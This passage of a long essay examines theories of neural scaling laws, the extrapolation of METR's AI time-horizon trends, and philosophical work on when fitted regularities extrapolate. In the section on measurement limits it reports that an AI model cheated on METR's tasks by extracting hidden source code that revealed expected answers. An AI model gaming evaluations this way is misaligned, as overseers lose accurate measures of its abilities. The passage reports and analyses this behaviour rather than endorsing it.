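2. Suppose that a token has an average loss of b before the network learns the skill it depends on, and a afterwards.
3. The network learns the most useful skills first. Once it has n of them, its loss exceeds a by (b − a) times the combined frequency of all the skills it still lacks.
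4. Adding up 1/k^(α+1) for every k above n gives roughly 1/(αn^α), so the excess loss is proportional to n^(−α).
5. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α).

The amount of training data limits learning in a similar way. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D tokens has a frequency proportional to 1/D. Then n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). If α is 0.5, the network must learn four times as many skills to halve the excess loss. This takes four times as many parameters but eight times as much text, because skill number 4n is 4^1.5 = 8 times rarer than skill number n.

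The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the size exponent. In the 2024 refit of DeepMind's runs, the size exponent was 0.35, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted data exponent was 0.37. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues also reported a larger exponent for data (0.095) than for size (0.076). Part of the problem may be that, in the model, parameters and data limit the number of skills separately. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more from the same data.

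They first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each, a small network received 100 bits and had to work out whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the average over all 500 fell smoothly, roughly as the model predicts. So the mechanism can produce a scaling law, at least on data designed to suit it.

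The test on real text is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens. The loss of the six smallest models they used fell as N^(−0.083), and they left out the seventh because it did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, the frequency of skills should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.083. To look for the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would have adjusted its parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which each token continued a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about −1.24. They considered the difference from −1.083 to be within the margin of error, since their method is uncertain by at least 0.2.

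That margin is too wide for the agreement to mean much, since it allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, including both the 0.076 of 2020 and the 0.35 of the refit. Michaud and colleagues also fitted the Pythia losses without a floor, although their derivation has one (the a in step 2). *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that adding the floor nearly doubles the exponent and cuts the squared error almost tenfold. The predicted exponent for the skills would then be about −1.16, which happens to be closer to the measured one.

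"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" says its riskiest assumption is that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces. But the loss on most tokens falls gradually across several model sizes. The paper suggests that this is because most tokens depend on many skills at once, though it acknowledges that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

Even if skills are discrete and their frequencies follow a power law, the scaling exponent depends on how training proceeds. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) considers two cases. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the excess loss falls as a power of the number of training steps, with exponent α/(α+1), as in the quantization model. If the network learns skills one after another at a steady rate, the exponent is α. If α is 0.5, the same data would give an exponent of 1/3 in the first case and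 1/2 in the second.

The idea also extends beyond text. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) examines AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of board positions follows a power law in their rank, as the quantization model requires of its data.

### Smooth versions of the same idea

Michaud and colleagues summarize several other theories that get a power law from the data without discrete skills. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan started from the number of dimensions, d, in which the data really varies. Photographs of a face have millions of pixels, for example, but might differ mainly in a few dozen ways, such as the angle of the head and the lighting. The data then lies on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold.

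A network with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional surface into about N patches, each of width N^(−1/d). If it fits a flat piece to each patch, the error is proportional to the width squared, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). Doubling the network halves the squared error when d = 4, but cuts it by only 7% when d = 40. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data. But Barkeshli and colleagues point out that text, a sequence of separate symbols, has no obvious manifold, so it isn't clear what d would be for a language model.

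Bahri and colleagues also related the exponents to the data's spectrum, and Alexander Maloney and colleagues solved a simplified network exactly to obtain a single law for both network size and amount of data. The spectrum is the amount of variation in the data along each independent direction. In natural images and text, a few directions account for most of the variation, and the variation along the rest falls off roughly as a power law. Simple linear networks provably learn the directions with the most variation first. More parameters or more training lets them learn directions with less variation, each of which lowers the loss less than the one before.

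The claim is that the data determine the exponent of the scaling law, so any network flexible enough to learn the data will have the same exponent, and a better design would change only the coefficient. The idea is attractive because it would explain why so many kinds of network follow power laws. However, the proofs mostly cover linear models, or networks that behave like them. These models learn weights for a fixed set of features, whereas language models learn the features themselves.

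### Predicting an exponent from the text

If the exponents come from the data, it should be possible to calculate them from measurements of the text before training a model. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this for the data exponent, using two measurements.

1. Tokens that are far apart in a text are less closely related. At a distance of n tokens, the strength of the relationship falls as n^(−q).
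2. An estimate of this relationship from D tokens has a random error of about 1/√D. A network can therefore detect it only up to the distance at which n^(−q) equals D^(−1/2), so the useful distance grows as D^(1/(2q)).
3. The next token is easier to predict from a longer stretch of preceding text. With n preceding tokens, the lowest possible loss exceeds its final floor by an amount proportional to n^(−p).
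4. Substituting the useful distance for n makes the excess loss fall as D^(−p/(2q)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they measured p = 0.325 and q = 0.88, so the exponent should be 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, p = 0.265 and q = 0.94 give 0.141. Ten times as much text should cut the excess loss by 35% for the stories and 28% for Wikipedia. They trained two transformer designs, and the measured slopes agreed with both predictions within statistical uncertainty.

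No other theory here has passed such a direct test on real text, though there are reasons for caution. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated p from the losses of trained networks, because counting every possible 20-token context is infeasible. The calculation is therefore not quite independent of training, although different kinds of network gave similar values. The test was also small. The useful distance never exceeded a few tens of tokens, while current models can process more than 100,000. Both predicted exponents are well below the 0.28 to 0.37 that researchers have fitted to DeepMind's much larger runs.

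### Fixed exponents from the network

The second kind of explanation starts from the network. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents are the same for a wide range of data and designs, and that only the coefficients vary. They borrow the term universality from physics, where systems that differ in detail can share the same exponents. Their argument rests on three earlier papers, each about a different source of error.

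The first source is unfinished training. The last step in a language model, the softmax, turns a list of scores into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident in the right token, each example adjusts its parameters less, so progress slows. According to Liu and Gore, this makes the excess loss fall as τ^(−1/3), where the training time τ is the sum of the step sizes.

The second source is the network's width m, the number of values it uses to represent each token. A language model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the resulting loss also falls as 1/m. The third source is the depth ℓ, the number of layers. Experiments suggest that most layers make similar small corrections, and if their errors are independent, averaging over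 the layers leaves a loss that falls as 1/ℓ. Altogether,

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀,

where L₀ is the floor. The law for compute follows from this formula.

1. If the network sees each token only once, training time is roughly proportional to D, so the first term falls as D^(−1/3).
2. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), so the second and third terms fall as N^(−1/3).
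3. The size and data terms now have the same exponent, so with C = 6ND it is best to increase N and D at the same rate, each as C^(1/2).
4. The excess loss then falls as C^(−1/6).

Ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−1/6), or 0.68, a fall of 32%. Halving the excess takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute. The total loss changes much less. With the constants that Liu and Gore fitted to DeepMind's runs, a model of Chinchilla's size has a floor of 1.762 and an excess of 0.187, for a total loss of 1.949. Ten times the compute lowers the excess to 0.127 and the total by 3%, to 1.889. The Chinchilla formula gives a fall of about 2.7% to 3.7%, depending on which published constants one uses, so measuring the loss of one larger model would hardly distinguish the two formulas.

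### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three sets of models. The table gives the exponents they found when these were free parameters in the fit.

| Models | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
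| Farseer | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

All the fitted exponents are close to the predicted ones, which is impressive for a theory that fixes them in advance. But two are further off than the stated errors suggest. The width exponent for Chinchilla is about two standard errors too low, and the parameter exponent for Farseer, a set of models from Houyi Li and colleagues, is about three standard errors too low.

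Liu and Gore call for more work to verify the hypothesis. They consider the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive because those models cover a limited range of sizes. In Farseer, width and depth always grow together, so the data can't separate their effects. Liu and Gore also expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, so they dropped the 10 of 245 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 of 404 Farseer runs with the highest loss. They chose how many to drop to minimize the uncertainty in the fitted constants. This is reasonable if the theory is right, but it tends to remove the runs that would count against the theory.

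Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same DeepMind runs differently and found less regularity. They allowed each model size its own floor, coefficient and exponent for data, and the exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, averaging 0.41. More flexible fits always produce more scattered exponents, but the result shows that the value of 0.34 depends partly on assuming one exponent and one floor for all the models.

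The coefficients are also hard to estimate. In Liu and Gore's theory, the best number of tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio of the data coefficient to the size coefficient, so small errors in that ratio become larger errors in the result. They estimate 60 ± 38 for Pythia and 21 for Farseer. For Chinchilla they estimate 36 with separate terms for width and depth, but their other fit to the same runs, which combines the two, implies 24. Even if the exponents are fixed, engineers would still need measurements to decide how to allocate compute.

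If the loss falls slowly because the softmax slows learning, a large network needs more training steps. Liu and Gore suggest that it could take these steps on text it has already seen, which would ease the shortage of text, provided the data is large and varied enough to begin with. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, by contrast, a network needs new text to detect relationships over longer distances. Repeated text helps for only a few passes, which suggests that both theories are partly right.

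### Changing the data

Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by changing the statistics of the data and measuring the exponents. If the power law comes from the data, the exponents should change, and data without power laws might not produce a scaling law at all. If the power law comes from the network, only the coefficients should change.

Barkeshli and colleagues did this with small transformers, most of them with two layers. They linked 8,192 points at random, with about 53,000 links, generated sequences by stepping from each point to one of its neighbours, and trained the network to predict the next point. Each point has about 13 neighbours, all equally likely to come next, so neither the points nor the steps between them have power-law frequencies. The loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best exponential curves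 had squared errors 7 and 24 times as large as those of the power laws.

So a scaling law doesn't require a power law in the data, but the exponents did depend on the data. On a smaller network of 1,000 points and 5,000 links, they were 0.67 and 0.68. Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards real language in stages. They first used text in which each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from real text, and then text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers.

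| Training text | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Each token depends only on the last | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The parameter exponent fell by roughly half, mostly at the first step, and the data exponent barely changed. Neither explanation predicts this combination. Liu and Gore cite the experiment as support for their view, and it shows that power laws can arise without power laws in the data. But it doesn't support fixed exponents, because the parameter exponent changed and the data exponent stayed well above 1/3.

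They have a reasonable defence. Their argument about the softmax applies when the right answer is usually clear enough for a good model to be confident. With 13 equally likely next steps, no model can be confident, and the text in the first row of the table is even harder to predict. The networks were also tiny and processed only 50 tokens at a time. The parameter exponents aren't directly comparable with the predicted 1/3, because that prediction assumes that width and depth grow together.

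The training recipe also matters. On real text, the parameter exponent was about 0.35 with the conventional rules for setting the initial parameters and step sizes, and about 0.5 with newer rules, although context length and the number of sequences per step also differed between these runs. The results also depend on which parameters are counted. When Barkeshli and colleagues left the embedding, the table of numbers that represents each token, out of the count, the best model size grew as C^0.74, close to the 2020 rule. When they included it, size and data grew at nearly the same rate, as DeepMind had found. They conclude that this choice explains much of the disagreement between the two sets of laws, and that the training schedule may matter more in deeper networks.

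Liu and Gore suggest that both kinds of theory may be true at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, and the statistics of the text determine the exponent. Later, the predictions become sharp and the exponent becomes 1/3. They can't test this with their three sets of models because all the models were trained on broad collections of text.

A direct test would be to continue the experiment of Cagnetta and colleagues with larger networks, longer contexts and much more text of the same two kinds. If the text sets the exponents, the slopes should stay near 0.185 and 0.141. If Liu and Gore are right, both should steepen towards 1/3. Liu and Gore would have to say in advance how sharp the networks' predictions must be before the slopes steepen, because otherwise they could dismiss any other exponent as belonging to the early stage.

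### The argument from history

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues reviewed the state of the theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The group included Eric Michaud, who proposed the quantization model. They ask why loss follows a power law and what sets the exponent, and answer, "We still do not know." They say a successful theory should predict the exponents in advance, from measurements of the data and the network, across realistic settings, and they see the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as a step in this direction.

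They also write that the observed exponents do not look like simple fractions, which conflicts with Liu and Gore's 1/3 and 1/6. Much of this disagreement may come from whether the fit includes a floor. Fits without one give exponents such as 0.076 and 0.083, and fits with one give 0.34 and 0.35.

Simon and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic, partly because of the history of physics. Kepler, Boyle, Hooke, Ohm and others found laws that scientists understood only later. Newton's *Principia* explained Kepler's third law after 68 years, and Bohr explained Balmer's formula after 28. Hestness and colleagues published their power laws in 2017, so the lack of an agreed explanation after nine years is weak evidence that no explanation exists.

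The list is biased because it contains only laws that survived. Hooke's and Ohm's laws are in textbooks because they work and because physicists eventually explained them. Kepler proposed the nested solids, the rule of 1596 and the third law to account for the same six planets, and only the third law made the list. The Titius–Bode law isn't on it, and neither is Pearl and Reed's population curve. The list would look the same whether scientists had eventually explained 10 regularities out of 12 or 10 out of 1,000. To estimate how likely neural scaling laws are to have a simple cause, a historian would have to collect the unexplained regularities that scientists took seriously at some past date, whether or not they lasted. The historian would then count how many turned out to have a simple cause.

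Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale measurements of neural networks don't follow a simple law, but they infer from the predictability of the loss that a simple explanation probably exists. Titius's formula also made a successful prediction and attracted many proposed mechanisms, so a good prediction and a list of candidate causes don't show that a simple cause exists.

Their better argument is that neural networks are unusually easy to study. Researchers can record every parameter and every adjustment during training, then rerun the experiment with different data, a different width or a different training rule. Kepler had one solar system and couldn't move the planets, whereas Barkeshli and colleagues could remove the power laws from their data and measure what happened to the loss.

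## Can trends in AI capability over time be extrapolated?

Unlike a neural scaling law, a trend in AI capability relates the performance of the best AI systems to their release dates. It depends on rising inputs, as Moore's law does. Extending it assumes that developers will keep increasing compute, data and spending, and improving their algorithms, as fast as before.

The trend in capability doesn't show how much each input contributed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimate that the compute used to train leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings, between GPT-2 in 2019 and the models of 2025. Over the same years, capability on their measure doubled about 12 times, or once every 207 days. The two counts are similar, but algorithms and training methods were improving too, so the trend fits equally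 well whether compute accounted for all of the growth in capability or only half. The two assumptions give different forecasts. If compute alone slowed to half its old growth rate, capability would double every 414 days under the first assumption and every 276 days under the second.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues did this work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, measured in human working time.

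1. METR collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. In one, which takes a person about 3 seconds, the answer is whichever of four files is a shell script. Another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about 8 hours.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate if there are no usable times.
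3. Each model attempts each task about eight times, which gives a success rate.
4. For each model, METR fits the curve p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success and β sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the logarithm of h against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

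If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, a model would succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about an hour, and models usually finish them faster. The people METR timed were new to each task. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so an hour of a contractor's work might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes.

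### Doubling times and the forecasts they give

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. The doubling time depends on both the tasks and the models included.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

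(METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row uses their old scores in both columns.)

The second row changed mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Poleg's *Old/New* reports doubling times of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023, using models up to April 2026.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The next table extends that figure at three rates.

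| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 41 hours | 138 hours |
| 131 days | 83 hours | 570 hours |
| 89 days | 206 hours | 3,500 hours |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects the same trend, counting 40 hours as a week of work, 167 as a month and 2,000 as a year. At the slowest rate, it projects about a week of work one year after Opus 4.6 and less than a month of work after two years. At the fastest rate, it projects more than a month of work after one year and almost two years of work after two years.

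Errors in the horizons matter much less than errors in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, a one-month horizon was about 4.8 years away at the old rate. Halving every horizon would delay it by only 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

The trend fitted to the longest period of data underpredicted later progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. If horizons had kept doubling every 207 days, as in the long-run trend, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of a little over 3 hours, about a quarter of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that o3 was above the long-run line and had warned that the trend might be speeding up, but they had few recent models to judge by.

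### Where the measurements run out

The 12-hour figure is uncertain. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, but it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at a few of them.

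The fit can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better. If Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task. More long tasks would constrain the far end of the curve, but the set has none over 30 hours and only 31 of 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves models above that limit out of its fit. This is sensible, but it removes the newest points, which would be the first to show a change of pace.

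Another problem arose in June, when METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
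| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference that would take more than a year of growth even at one doubling every 89 days.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but they see no reason why tasks longer than today's should follow the same line.

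METR has since used other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

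### The case for faster growth

Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The main argument for acceleration is that AI systems could do part of the research that improves them. Kwa and colleagues expected this to happen on a large scale once horizons reached tens of hours.

If each improvement speeds up the next, growth is faster than exponential. Suppose one doubling takes 120 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The first three take 325 days instead of 360, a difference that would be hard to detect in METR's data. But infinitely many such doublings would take 120/0.1 = 1,200 days, so the horizon would become infinite in a little over three years. Kwa and colleagues point out that an infinite horizon isn't absurd. A system with one could complete tasks of any length at the given success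 rate, but it would not be all-powerful.

In November 2026, METR published a study of research at Anthropic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range was about 1.3 to 3 times), and that research by AI systems probably caused most of the acceleration.

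This is the most direct evidence that the feedback has begun, but it covers only one company. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. One change of speed is weak evidence for that, because a single doubling of the rate would give a steeper exponential, whereas self-improvement requires the rate to keep rising.

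### The case for no change

The estimate for Anthropic relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch looks at which AI systems do well on which tests, and from this estimates each system's ability and each test's difficulty together. Nguyen and Fithian explain that this method combines many benchmarks into one score, but that a point of that score, unlike an hour of human work, has no meaning outside the index.

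Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026 it estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the index accelerated once and then climbed steadily. Steady gains on such a scale roughly correspond to a constant doubling time. When Nguyen and Fithian calculated ability scores from METR's tasks, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

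Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate has not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. He considers the unreleased models decisive, because including them raises the estimate for Anthropic to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The comparison has to treat both periods alike, because companies have their internal models before the public does. Adding internal models only to the recent end of the series would make the trend steeper even if the pace were constant.

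### The case for slower growth

Kwa and colleagues report that training compute has doubled every 6 to 10 months. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by between 64 and about 1,000. If the compute a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, each unit will cost a quarter as much by then, so spending would have to grow 16- to 256-fold. If a training run costs $300 million today, its counterpart in five years would cost between about $5 billion and $77 billion. Companies might pay the lower figure, but the upper one would be hard to sustain without enormous revenue. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the trend in AI capability somewhat, with better algorithms making up part of the difference.

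Kwa and colleagues also consider that the faster growth since 2024 may be a one-time gain. Developers had begun using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. If the easy improvements from this method run out, growth will slow, although they thought the method more likely to raise the growth rate. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), notes that every task in METR's set could be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The trend may therefore describe the kind of work at which AI improves fastest.

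Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google support this suspicion. He reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If real work were harder by a constant factor, the forecasts would be late by only a few doublings. Naam claims that the gap is widening, which would be a much more serious problem for extrapolation. However, four months is only about one doubling at METR's rate since 2023, so his claim needs data from a longer period.

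METR's earlier evidence supported the opposite conclusion. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks, but their success rate on tasks under an hour long rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, and writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

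Some of the tasks in the November update are closer to research. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how far behind the models are on tasks that need judgement, but METR would have to repeat the tests on later models to find out how quickly models are catching up.

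## What separates regularities that extrapolate from those that fail?

The Titius–Bode law gave good distances for Uranus and Ceres but failed at Neptune in 1846. Balmer's formula fitted only four spectral lines when he found it but turned out to hold for dozens. Philosophers have looked for the difference in how people fit a formula, what else they know about its subject, and whether the relation holds when conditions change. Physicists have added the idea that in some systems most of the details don't matter.

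### Restraint in fitting

Scientists usually give a theory more credit for predicting an observation than for accommodating one they already had, even though the theory and the observation are the same in both cases. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the difference to overfitting. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, illustrates overfitting with a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. The claim that the bus repeats this three-day cycle forever fits the times perfectly. A theorist can't fit a theory this way to arrival times they haven't seen, so a successful prediction is evidence that they did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober consider accommodation a poor method only when the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting.

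In the 1970s the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to discount a good fit. His Akaike information criterion favors the formula with the highest log L − d, where L is the likelihood (the probability of the data under the fitted formula) and d is the number of fitted constants. Norton illustrates why a good fit should be discounted with a random sample of 100 people, 57 of them women, from a population that is exactly half female. A proportion of 57 percent fits this sample better than the true value of 50 percent.

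1. For this sample, a fitted share of 57% has a log L that is 0.98 higher than that of the true share, 50%.
2. New samples will contain 50 women on average. For them, the log L of the fitted share is on average 0.99 lower than that of the true share.
3. Most samples are closer to 50 than this one. Averaged over all possible samples, the gain and the loss are each about a half, so together they come to 1.
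4. The fit to the data in hand therefore exaggerates the fit to new data by about 1 for each fitted constant, or by d for d constants.

Suppose a spring stretches by 2.1, 3.9, 6.1, 7.9 and 10.0 centimetres under loads of 1 to 5 newtons, with a typical measurement error of 0.1 centimetres. A straight line through the origin has one constant, while a quartic curve (a polynomial up to x⁴) has five and can therefore pass through all five points.

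| | Straight line | Quartic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Log L, compared with a perfect fit | −1.96 | 0 |
| Constants, d | 1 | 5 |
| Log L − d | −2.96 | −5 |
| Stretch at 3.5 newtons (cm) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Stretch at 10 newtons (cm) | 20 | 155 |

The line scores better, and anyone who knows springs would agree with that choice. But Akaike's correction estimates how well each formula would do, on average, if someone repeated the experiment with the same five loads. The calculation doesn't involve a load of 10 newtons. If the spring gives way at 6 newtons, both formulas are wrong at 10, but their scores don't change.

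The calculation also assumes that the true relation belongs to the family of formulas under test, which is usually in doubt outside the range of the data. Pearl and Reed's population curve fits the censuses up to 1910 no better than a version that bends later and has a ceiling of 296 million. If the later bend counts as an extra constant, Akaike's criterion favours the original curve, even though the United States passed its ceiling in the 1960s.

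Hitchcock and Sober's argument also works only if overfitted theories fail more often than restrained ones when tested, but near the existing data they often don't. The quartic curve is badly overfitted, yet it correctly predicts the stretch at 3.5 newtons. A defender can reasonably reply that a success counts for more when the prediction is further from the data. But the success of a single prediction then depends on where the theorist chose to make it, and a restrained formula can also fail far from the data.

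Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation, or forming a hypothesis to fit data already collected, also has an advantage. A scientist who has made a prediction has a motive to fake or select data that confirm it, and may honestly see what they expect to see. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and over 40 French scientists reported seeing its effects, although N-rays don't exist. A scientist who forms a hypothesis only after collecting the data can't have faked the data to support it.

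Suppose a hypothesis has an 80% chance of being right if the data are accurate and a 30% chance if they aren't. If the data are 95% likely to be accurate, the hypothesis has a 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 77.5% chance of being right. If they are only 85% likely to be accurate, the chance is 72.5%.

Dellsén accepts that prediction may have other advantages. He also counts an observation as a prediction whenever the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if someone had already made it. The later hydrogen lines therefore have both advantages, since Balmer had not used them to build his formula and Vogel and Huggins had measured them without knowing it.

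### Background facts

Even when a formula is fitted with restraint, another formula always fits the same data and extrapolates differently. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an extreme example. Call a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future date T and is green, or if it is not examined before T and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second statement implies that emeralds first examined after T will be blue.

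The form of the two claims doesn't show which one to believe, even though the definition of "grue" mentions a date and the usual definition of "green" doesn't. Suppose someone starts with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which covers things that are blue if examined before T and green otherwise. In that language, green things are those that are grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise, so "green" is the word whose definition needs a date.

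If some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can safely infer that all bismuth does, but we can't infer in the same way that all wax melts at 91 °C because some samples do. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that the difference lies entirely in facts about the materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, though there are exceptions such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures.

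Norton concludes that "all induction is local", meaning that no universal rule determines which patterns to extend. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that green is a natural kind and grue isn't, and Norton replies that scientists identify natural kinds from their current theories. Emeralds, for example, are green because of traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and these traces don't depend on when someone first looks at the stone.

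Fitting a curve also depends on such facts. Simplicity alone doesn't determine which curve to choose, because rescaling an axis in the right way turns any curve into a straight line. Astronomers plot a planet's position against time rather than the day of the week because they already believe that time matters. Someone who studies growth will try an exponential before a five-term polynomial, even though the exponential has infinitely many terms when written as a power series.

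Balmer's formula held for hydrogen in white stars as well as in glass tubes, but it failed when he changed n from 2 to 3 and kept the constant B unchanged. He had reason to expect the same lines from the star and the tube because both contained the same element. Nothing he knew about hydrogen gave him a comparable reason to expect B to stay the same when n changed.

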